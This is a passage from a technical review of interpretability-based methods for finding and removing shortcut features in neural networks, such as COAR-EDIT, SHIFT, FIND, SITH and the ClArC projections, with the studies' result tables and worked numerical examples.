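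Switching off filters A and B together raises the margin by 5, but switching off either one alone has no effect. If each run switches off a random 5% of the filters, B is off in about 5% of the runs in which A is off. Switching off A therefore raises the margin by an average of 5% of 5, or 0.25, so A's score is about −0.25, and so is B's. Randomly switching off filters thus gives both a nonzero score, but adding the scores predicts that switching off the pair would raise the margin by only 0.5, a tenth of the true effect.

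Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and its components here are rows of its weight matrices. The last three columns show the average correlation between predicted and measured margins. The gradient estimate is a version of attribution patching that works on weights instead of activations.

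| Network | Components | Ablated passes per image | COAR | Single ablation | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The comparison favours COAR, because the test ablated the same share of components as the runs that COAR learned from. On the ResNet-50, that meant ablating more than 1,100 filters at a time, while a typical repair switches off 3 to 210. Single ablation might do better on such small sets. COAR still led when the test ablated 10% of the filters instead of 5%, but its correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

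For the ResNet-50, COAR used 100,000 passes per image, about 4.4 times as many as testing each filter once. At that rate, an audit set of 100 images would need 10 million passes. Engineers can run far fewer, since COAR was still more accurate than single ablation with 20,000 passes per image, slightly fewer than single ablation needs.

The scores also predicted the effects of ablations in models that don't work with ordinary photographs. The correlation was about 0.7 for a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, 0.85 for GPT-2 on children's stories, and 0.66 for the language model Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions about a text.

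### Turning the scores into a correction

COAR-EDIT uses the scores to choose which components to switch off. It computes COAR scores for every target and reference example, then compares the two groups for each component with a two-sample t-statistic:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(T)}{|T|}+\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(R)}{|R|}}}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of target examples, $R$ is the set of reference examples, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of component $i$'s scores in each set. To raise the margins on the target examples, COAR-EDIT ablates the $k$ components with the most negative $\tau$.

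Suppose that the audit set has four target and four reference X-rays, and that two filters have these invented scores:

| | Filter C | Filter D |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on target examples | −0.5, −0.7, −0.6, −0.6 | −1.6, −0.2, −1.0, −0.8 |
| Scores on reference examples | 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | −1.1, 0.3, −0.5, −0.3 |
| Means | −0.6 and 0 | −0.9 and −0.4 |
| Variance in each set | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| $\tau$ | −0.6 / 0.05 = −12 | −0.5 / 0.354 = −1.4 |

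Filter D lowers the margins on the target examples more, by 0.9 on average, but its effect varies from image to image and it also affects the reference examples. COAR-EDIT would ablate filter C first.

The statistic doesn't ensure that ablation leaves the reference margins unchanged. A filter that averages 0 on the target examples and +0.6 on the reference examples, with the same small variance as filter C, also gets −12. Ablating it wouldn't correct the errors and would lower the margins on images that the network gets right. This can easily happen with shortcuts, because a tag filter helps on tagged pre-puberty X-rays, which belong among the reference examples. Engineers could guard against this by considering only components with a negative mean on the target examples and limiting how much the reference margins may fall.

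Shah and colleagues reported these results in 2024:

| Fault | Components ablated | Accuracy on affected images | Other accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 210 of 22,720 | Worst group, 64% to 83% | Average accuracy stayed at about 87% |
| CelebA: gender | 26 of 22,720 | Worst group, 47% to 85% | Average accuracy fell by 5 points from 96% |
| CIFAR-10: planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% to 84% | Without the trigger, 89% to 88% |
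| CLIP: misleading words in the picture | 300 of 82,944 | 51% to 89% | Without the words, no loss from 95% |

The planted trigger resembles the hospital tag. The researchers put a small blue square on half of the airplane pictures in the training data, and the network learned to classify any image with the square as an airplane. Ten pairs of images, with and without the square, were enough to find the 25 filters. Heat maps suggest the filters responded to the square. After the edit, the correlation between the network's margins on images with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

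In the CLIP test, Shah and colleagues chose the components to edit using pictures with words added by computer. The edit also raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with real written labels, a kind of image they had not used to make the edit.

COAR-EDIT can also correct a single mistake. A ResNet-50 had classified a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and ablating 3 of its 22,720 filters corrected the answer. Shah and colleagues made a separate edit for each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, and the median loss of overall accuracy was at most 0.2 percentage points. An edit can have larger effects on similar images. The ballpoint edit raised the margin on a photograph of a quill by 2.7, but lowered the margins on three photographs of crosswords by more than 5 each. An audit of such an edit should therefore include images that resemble the corrected one, because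 a random sample would contain very few of them.

The results on Waterbirds and CelebA are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, COAR-EDIT needed only 10 target and 10 reference images for Waterbirds, and 20 of each for CelebA, but the researchers chose $k$ by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels. Second, they did not try the same edit with scores from single ablation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on COAR's more accurate scores.

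Zeroing a whole filter is a blunt correction, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers disagree about whether the components that cause an error are also the best ones to edit. Work since 2024 has mostly tried to measure components more accurately, especially in language models. COAR's additive scores have also drawn criticism. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, replace the linear regression with a small neural network that can represent how two or three parts act together. They vary up to 32 particles at a time in the input data instead of ablating components. A ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters, so testing every pair this way would be impractical.

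### Components that compensate for an ablation

In self-repair, other components make up for one that has been ablated, as the eight backup heads do in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring each component's effect twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a set of components already known to matter. They rank the components by how much their effect grew. In the earlier example, ablating filter B does nothing while A is on, but raises the margin by 5 once A is off.

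For GPT-2's name task, this ranking separated the eight backup heads from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation and 0.67 for the best gradient method on the intact network. Removing three other heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, gave an average of 0.40, so the method finds backups for the particular heads removed. It takes about twice as much computation as single ablation. Engineers repairing an image network could use it after a first edit, with the ablated filters as the known set, to look for filters that have taken over their role, but the study tested only attention heads in language models.

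In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer a different explanation of self-repair. They argue that the compensating components already work against the main one in the intact network, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the margin, and a later neuron reads its output and subtracts 1. Ablating the first neuron removes both contributions, so the margin falls by only 2 even though no other component has switched on to compensate.

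To test this, they had four language models judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the activations of these core neurons by varying amounts and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict. They expected a straight line,

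$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

$E_r$ is the contribution of unit $r$, and $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the core neuron at its own activation, −1 gives it the activation from the partner statement, and 0 puts it halfway between the two. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the unit counteracts the core neuron. A reserve component that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

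The responses were close to straight lines. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, and all seven counteracted the core heads. This is evidence against describing the backups as dormant. The evidence is narrow, because it comes from one kind of true-or-false question and one older task. The researchers also selected units whose output was obviously connected to truth or falsehood.

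The same scale shows why setting an activation to zero can be misleading. Suppose a neuron in the bone-age network has an activation of 4 on a tagged X-ray and 2 on the same X-ray without the tag. The midpoint is 3, so an activation of 2 is a dose of −1 and an activation of 0 is a dose of −3. Zero is three times as far from the midpoint as either of the neuron's actual activations. Setting the activation to 2 would better test what happens when the tag is absent. Pahde and colleagues' use of an average over images without the cue follows the same logic.

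Under both accounts of self-repair, the effect of ablating one component on its own is a good guide to what that ablation will do in a correction, including any compensation. But engineers can't assume that these effects add up across a whole list of components, so they should also ablate the list together and measure the result.

### When attribution scores and causal effects disagree

Some attribution scores don't measure the effect of an ablation. In April 2026, Nadaf's *reward-lens* examined two reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The final score is a weighted sum of what each layer has written to a shared list of numbers, so each layer's direct contribution is easy to calculate. For the 64 main parts of each model, Nadaf compared these attribution scores with the results of activation patching, which swaps activations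 between a preferred and a rejected answer.

Ranking the parts by direct contribution gave a different order from ranking them by effect under patching. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When the first model judged helpfulness, the three parts with the largest direct contributions were all in the last three layers, while the three with the largest effects under patching were in the first two. Nadaf attributes this to other paths compensating for a late layer, while nothing downstream can replace an early one. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, and each model had only three pairs.

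The two measures would differ even without any compensation. A direct contribution leaves out everything a layer does through later layers, so it usually understates the effect of early layers. Patching an early layer can overstate its role in an error, because the later layers all build on its output, and replacing that output with the one from a different answer can change almost everything the network computes. A large effect shows that the network needs the layer, but not that the layer is responsible for one particular error. In an audit, the reference examples would reveal such a layer, because ablating it would also worsen the network's output on them.

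Other methods show a smaller gap. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the correlation between rankings from attribution patching and activation patching was 0.35 to 0.72 on a stricter scale that counts how many pairs of components are in the same order. But *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports median rank correlations of only 0.18 and 0.16 between ablation effects and scores from RelP, a modified gradient method, in two recent language models. When agreement is that weak, a shortlist based on attribution scores could omit the components responsible for an error, and ablating only the listed components would not reveal the omission. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by also ablating a random sample of low-ranked components.

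## Finding and disabling features that a reviewer can name

Ablation shows which components influence an answer, but not whether they should. If switching off a filter in the bone-age network lowers the score for "pre-puberty", the filter might respond to the hospital tag or to open growth plates. A radiologist can find out which by looking at the X-rays that activate the filter most. Because the radiologist is judging the network's features instead of its answers, a correction is possible even when every available pre-puberty X-ray has a tag and no other X-ray does.

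### Word clouds and majority votes

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked crowd workers to judge the features of small convolutional networks that classify text. Each network computes 30 features before its output layer. A feature's value is the strongest response of a filter that slides along the text, covering two, three or four words at a time. For each feature, the software shows the training phrases that produced these responses as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

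Ten workers look at each cloud and say which class it suggests, if any. The output layer's weights show which class the feature actually supports. If the majority names a different class or none, the software disables the feature with a mask:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big).$$

Here $f$ holds the 30 feature values, $W$ and $b$ are the output layer's weights and biases, and $p$ holds the class probabilities. $Q$ is a matrix, initially all ones, that multiplies $W$ entry by entry. Setting column $i$ of $Q$ to zero disables feature $i$. The software then retrains the output layer on the original data and leaves the filters unchanged.

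To check that workers can judge features this way, the researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor. They measured performance by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Disabling the ten features that workers rated highest lowered F1 from 0.732 to 0.676. Disabling the ten they rated lowest raised it to 0.743, a gain well within the variation between runs. The same check failed for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. Disabling their ten highest-rated features made almost no difference, and disabling the middle ten did more harm. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds misrepresented what LSTM features respond to.

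They then tried to reduce gender bias in two tasks. The first was telling surgeons from nurses in *Bias in Bios*. The second was recognising abusive tweets, using training data that led networks to flag harmless texts about women. To measure bias, they compared the false-positive rate on texts that mention women with the rate on all texts, did the same for men, and added the two absolute differences. If a network flags 10% of all harmless texts, 18% of those about women and 9% of those about men, the gap is 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. They calculated a second gap in the same way from false-negative rates. The table gives averages over three networks.

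| Task and reviewer | Features disabled, of 30 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Crowd majority | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| One strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive tweets, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Crowd majority | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| One strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

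The crowd's votes more than halved one of the gaps for surgeons and nurses, but they made the tweet networks more biased. Those networks were also more biased on a second dataset, comments from Wikipedia. Both increases come from the same votes, so they are not independent failures.

Workers had instructions not to treat gendered words as evidence for a class. But many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible", and workers reasonably judged these features relevant to abuse. With 12 other features disabled, the retrained output layer probably relied more on these mixed features. The strict annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, including those that also detected abuse. This reduced both gaps on the tweets but lowered F1 by 4 points.

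Disabling features also helped when the test data came from a new source. Networks trained to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg. Workers disabled 14 of the 30 features on average. F1 on the newsgroups fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages about religion it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. Sentiment classifiers trained on clothing reviews had fewer irrelevant features, and disabling six of them raised F1 on music reviews only slightly, from 0.695 to 0.701.

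FIND is hard to apply to larger networks for two reasons. Even the smaller version of the language model BERT has 768 features before its output layer, and ten people would have to look at each. A single feature can also respond to several patterns, as with the abusive and gendered phrases, and any vote on such a feature is partly wrong.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of features, in the hope that each feature will respond to only one thing. It has two parts. An encoder turns a layer's activations $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i$, and a decoder adds up the features' directions $v_i$ to rebuild $x$:

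$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version of $x$. The second term penalises feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with few features.

A layer with two neurons shows the effect. Suppose the decoder has learned the directions (0.6, 0.8) for "female pronoun", (1, 0) for "nursing" and (0, 1) for "university", and that a biography produces the activations (4, 4). Four units each of "nursing" and "university" would reproduce these activations with a penalty of 8. Five units of "female pronoun" and one of "nursing" would also reproduce them, but with a penalty of 6, so training favours this description. Ablating "female pronoun" then subtracts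 (3, 4) and leaves (1, 0), which is the "nursing" part. Setting either neuron to zero would not separate "female pronoun" from "nursing", because both neurons carry the pronoun.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for the layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each autoencoder splits 512 activations into 32,768 features, with an average of 3 to 215 active at a time, depending on the layer. Machine-learning researchers rated how interpretable neurons and features were on a scale from 0 to 100. The neurons with the most influence on a task using *Bias in Bios* scored 36.0, and the most influential autoencoder features scored 81.5.

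The autoencoders leave 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. When Marks and colleagues ablate a feature, they keep this remainder, so the network loses only what they chose to remove. A shortcut that is partly in the remainder would survive, since the remainder has no features that a reviewer could inspect.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Their method, SHIFT, uses these features to correct a classifier.

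1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the probability of the correct label. The software uses gradients, recomputed in ten steps between the feature's own activation and zero. It adds up the effects over all the words in a text and averages them over texts.
2. Keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold.
3. Show each one to a person, with the passages that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most when it is off. The passages come from general text, so this step needs no further examples from the task.
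4. Ablate the features that the person judges irrelevant.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier's output layer on the same data as before, with those features still off.

The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

Of the 67 features above the threshold, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. One of these responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The researchers kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". The table's gender column shows how often the answer agreed with the person's gender. A classifier that ignores gender is expected to score 50%.

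| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, output layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

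With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data. Ablating neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers used gender labels from the balanced set to choose them. They had planned to judge the neurons by eye as well, but gave up because hardly any were interpretable.

Retraining on data in which gender still predicted the label could have restored the shortcut, as ordinary retraining did in Enouen and Galhotra's concept models. SHIFT probably avoided this because the reviewers removed 55 of the 67 influential features. They also knew that gender was the shortcut, and gendered pronouns are easy to recognise. The experiment therefore shows that a person can sort features when they know what to look for, which is easier than noticing an unexpected shortcut.

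### The SHIFT score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this experiment into a benchmark for autoencoders. A good autoencoder should let someone remove gender and leave profession intact. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}.$$

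Each $A$ is a classifier's accuracy for profession on the balanced test set. With the figures above, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and ablating neurons scores 0.44. These scores use average accuracy. With worst-group accuracy, SHIFT scores only (76.0 − 24.4) / (91.9 − 24.4) = 0.76.

A benchmark has to run many times, so Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave the model five passages that activated a feature and the five words that the feature promoted most, and the model rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. They also labeled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the model's instructions where its ratings differed from theirs. After these adjustments, the model's agreement with the researchers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for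 profession. The model often gave a 0 to related features, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as a relation.

These mistakes mattered little for ranking autoencoders. Scores with and without the model's judgements had a correlation of 0.81, and the version without them takes seconds to compute. However, that version needs gender labels, because it chooses features by their effect on a classifier trained to predict gender. In an audit, the reviewer would already have to know the shortcut and have examples labeled for it.

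Karvonen and colleagues also devised a test that needs no shortcut. They train a separate classifier for each of several professions, ablate the features most important to one of them, and check whether only that classifier gets worse. The newer TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders did better than the standard design on both tests. A TopK autoencoder on a single layer was enough to remove the shortcut effectively, whereas the original SHIFT used autoencoders throughout the model.

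### Larger models

CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaces SHIFT's gradient estimates with a regression. It predicts the label from the features of one layer, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and ranks features by the size of their coefficients. The researchers then picked out the gender features by hand and set them to zero. They repeated the experiment with professors and nurses on two larger language models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. These are the worst-group accuracies:

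| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone left the worst group less accurate here than on Pythia-70M, and retraining the output layer added another 22 to 49 points. The ablation still mattered, because training on the same data without it produced the original classifier.

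On the larger model, the concept bottleneck did as well as the best feature-based method, and nobody had to look for the features behind the fault. It classifies a biography only by its similarity to a list of keywords, which in Marks and colleagues' version were 20 words such as "hospital", "triage" and "tenure". Listing what should count is easy when telling nurses from professors, but would be harder when estimating bone age.

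On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude human review of the selected features, 59 for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT. At a minute per feature, review would take far longer than computation with either method, and the total would be about 61 minutes for CircuitLasso and 86 for SHIFT. Nearly half of that difference would come from CircuitLasso's shorter list of features.

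### Language models as judges

SITH, a method that Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied to CLIP, leaves the judging to a language model. It needs neither an autoencoder nor any images, because it takes its features directly from the weights of CLIP's attention heads. A head moves information from one part of the image to another, and a matrix $W$ determines what it moves. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate channels:

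$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Channel $i$ reads the direction $u_i$, writes the direction $v_i$, and has strength $\sigma_i$. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero switches off that channel and leaves the rest of the head working.

To describe a channel, SITH picks a few phrases whose CLIP representations add up to roughly $v_i$. It adds phrases one at a time, favouring those that match the part of $v_i$ not yet explained and resemble the phrases already chosen, since a coherent list is easier to judge. SITH described one channel as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The model's last four layers contain 4,096 channels, far too many for a person to review comfortably, so GPT-5-mini used the lists to select the channels relevant to a task.

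On Waterbirds, switching off the channels related to backgrounds raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6% and its overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Switching off the same number of channels at random lowered both slightly, so the gains depended on which channels were switched off. An earlier method that removes whole heads reached 68.0% in the worst group, so most of the gain there is available without splitting the heads.

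The same approach hardly worked on violent and sexual content. The researchers switched off the related channels, then searched a mixed collection with unsafe queries to try to retrieve the safe counterparts. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% with text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% with image queries. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3% with text and 62.3% with images. Switching off a channel may not change the model's behaviour much, even if the channel has a readable label.

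A rise in accuracy is only indirect evidence that the language model picked the right channels. FIND's tweet networks show that sensible verdicts on individual features can still produce a worse network. The reviewer can also use the blind check for proposed labels here, judging a sample of features before seeing the model's verdicts.

### Whether the features can be relied on

A reviewer's verdicts apply to the features of one autoencoder. Gentile and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different features. If an engineer trains a new one, feature 22,029 may no longer have anything to do with women's biographies, and the old list of features to ablate is useless. The correction may still be sound, since two autoencoders could divide the same information about gender in different ways. To check, the engineer can train a second autoencoder from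 a different random start, have the reviewer judge its features, and compare the two corrected classifiers on the audit set. Similar answers, especially in the worst group, would suggest that the repair doesn't depend on one particular set of features.

Gentile and colleagues also describe absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower feature activates instead. A feature for women's names might respond to most names but not to "Maria", because "Maria" has its own feature. A reviewer would not see this gap in the passages that activate the general feature most. Ablating the general feature would leave the classifier able to recognise Marias as women, and the narrow feature's average effect might be too small for it to be shown to the reviewer.

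### Fitting a direction to a known cue

When the reviewer already suspects a particular cue, engineers can skip the autoencoder and fit a single direction to examples with and without the cue, as the ClArC ("class artifact compensation") methods do. These methods need only a yes-or-no label for each example, so they also work for cues that nobody could outline in an image, such as a change in brightness.

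The obvious method, using the weights of a linear classifier trained on the activations, can give the wrong direction. Suppose that a tag raises the activation of only the first of two neurons, while the brightness of the X-ray raises or lowers both activations by the same amount. Subtracting the second activation from the first detects the tag best, because this cancels the brightness. The classifier's weights are then (1, −1), although the tag changes the activations along (1, 0).

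Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, recommend a direction based on covariance instead:

$$h = \sum_x \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)\big(t(x) - \bar t\,\big).$$

Here $a(x)$ holds the activations for image $x$, $t(x)$ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if not, and the bars mark averages. The result points from the average activations without the cue to the average activations with it. In the example, brightness averages out over many images and leaves (1, 0). To test this on real networks, the researchers added a cue to images and compared the average change in activations with the direction each method found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.9 for the covariance method and below 0.6 for the classifiers.

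Averages also have a weakness when the cue is correlated with a class. If most tagged X-rays come from younger children, the direction will represent young bones as well as the tag. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by comparing the same images with and without the cue. For light reflections on skin-lesion photographs, this raised the direction's average similarity to the true change from 0.47 to 0.62.

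### Projecting the direction out or penalising its use

P-ClArC changes the activations while the network is running and needs no retraining. It sets the amount of the cue to its average over images without it:

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - \bar a_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $v$ is the cue's direction, scaled to length one. With the tag direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activations (5, 10), the amount of "tag" is 11. If clean X-rays average 3, P-ClArC subtracts 8 times the direction and leaves (0.2, 3.6).

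This gives every image the same value along $v$, so the network loses anything else it encodes there. To check how much that might be, Bareeva and colleagues looked at how clean skin photographs varied along the reflection direction. The photographs would hardly vary if the direction represented only reflections, but they varied considerably. Those with pale skin or white patches, both of which could matter for a diagnosis, scored high.

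RR-ClArC instead retrains the later layers to ignore the direction. It adds a penalty to the loss,

$$L_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a)\cdot h\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The penalty is zero when small changes along $h$ have no effect on the output. This is Ross and colleagues' penalty applied to a direction inside the network instead of to marked pixels. The earlier layers stay frozen so that the direction keeps its meaning.

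This example shows why retraining can preserve more of the useful signal. Suppose the tag direction is again (0.6, 0.8), open growth plates change the activations along (1, 0), and the output responds only to the first neuron, with a gradient of (0.5, 0). P-ClArC removes the part of the growth-plate signal that lies along the tag direction, which leaves (0.64, −0.48) and reduces the response to growth plates from 0.5 to 0.32. RR-ClArC could instead change the gradient to (0.5, −0.375). The response to the tag would then be 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.375 × 0.8 = 0, and the response to growth plates would still be 0.5.

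Dreyer and colleagues tested both methods on ISIC by hiding an almost invisible text message in the images of one class, using the least significant digits of the pixel values. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy when every image contains the message.

| Network | Original | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
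| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% |

In all three networks, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the message, but it lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2 to 6 points. P-ClArC severely reduced the EfficientNet's accuracy. Ross and colleagues' original penalty raised accuracy on images with the message by only 4 to 8 points, because a mask for a cue that covers the whole image also covers the lesion. In a similar test on bone age, the researchers brightened the X-rays of one class. RR-ClArC raised a VGG-16's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 49.8% to 77.7% and left it at 78.8% on normal ones.

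The penalty can also apply to a single class. The researchers planted a timestamp on photographs of tench, a kind of fish. They then stopped the network from using timestamps to recognise tench but still let it use similar patterns to recognise digital clocks. P-ClArC applies its correction to every class, and its accuracy on classes such as digital clocks fell.

### Correcting only where the cue appears

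Bareeva and colleagues answer the objection by leaving the network unchanged for most images. Their method, R-ClArC, first runs the network normally. It then checks whether a detector finds the cue, whether the predicted class is one that the cue is known to favour, or both. It applies P-ClArC and reruns the later layers only if the check succeeds.

The researchers corrected ISIC networks for band-aids, skin-marker ink and reflections at once. The table shows results for the version that requires both conditions. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with an added reflection.

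| Network | Original | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79.5% / 20.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 79.2% / 27.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% / 50.1% | 61.0% / 45.1% | 83.0% / 50.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% / 57.9% | 51.5% / 51.7% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

R-ClArC kept clean accuracy within a percentage point of the original, while P-ClArC lost 16 to 34 points. R-ClArC's advantage grows with the number of cues. On synthetic bird images with ten planted cues, P-ClArC lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, while R-ClArC left it unchanged.

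But R-ClArC also repaired little. It raised accuracy on images with a reflection by 0.2 points for the ResNet-18 and by 7 points for the VGG-16, compared with 37 points for P-ClArC on the VGG-16. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction when they should. Checking only the predicted class worked better on these images, with accuracies of 47.7%, 59.5% and 65.7% for the three networks. On clean images, it lowered the EfficientNet's accuracy by 7 points but barely lowered that of the other two.

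Results on photographs with naturally occurring cues are harder to interpret. Every version of R-ClArC lowered the EfficientNet's accuracy on them from 83.9% to about 60%, while the other two networks stayed the same or improved slightly. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 56 images, in which each image would account for almost 2 points, but a drop of 23 points is too large to explain by the small sample. R-ClArC does apply its correction to these images, and when it does, it removes the same useful information as P-ClArC. A tagged X-ray, for example, would still lose whatever the network encodes about growth plates along the tag direction.

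## Choosing the correction: edit, local training, retraining or a runtime fix

After an audit points to certain filters, heads or directions, engineers have to decide what to change. Besides switching parts off, they have seven main options.

| Correction | What it needs | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one layer | One or a few pairs of original and altered inputs | One weight matrix | Subtract the stored update |
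| Train only the located layers | Corrected examples, plus examples of behaviour to keep | The chosen layers | Remove the added weights |
| Retrain everything | Corrected examples in which the shortcut fails | Every layer | Restore a saved copy |
| Retrain the last layer | Examples balanced across the groups | The output layer | Put back the old output layer |
| Ablate a concept during fine-tuning | A direction for the concept, and the fine-tuning data | What the network learns from that data | Return to the copy saved before fine-tuning |
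| Correct at runtime | A direction, and usually a test for when to use it | Activations on some inputs | Switch it off |
| Edit stored examples | A system that compares inputs with a store | The store | Restore the old store |

Engineers can reverse any of these corrections by restoring a saved copy of the original network. The methods differ more when only one of ten corrections was a mistake. Engineers can switch off a single runtime fix, but to remove one correction from a fully retrained network, they have to train it again without the examples used for that correction.

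### Rewriting one layer

A layer can be treated as a memory that turns each list of numbers it receives, the key, into another list, the value. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (2021), used this idea to help an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van, marked the road and pasted a snow texture over it. The activations that entered a chosen layer at the snowy patch gave the keys $k^*$. The activations that left the layer at the same place in the original photograph gave the values $v^*$. They then changed the layer's weights $W$ so that snow produced the values for road:

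$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\rVert,\qquad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}.$$

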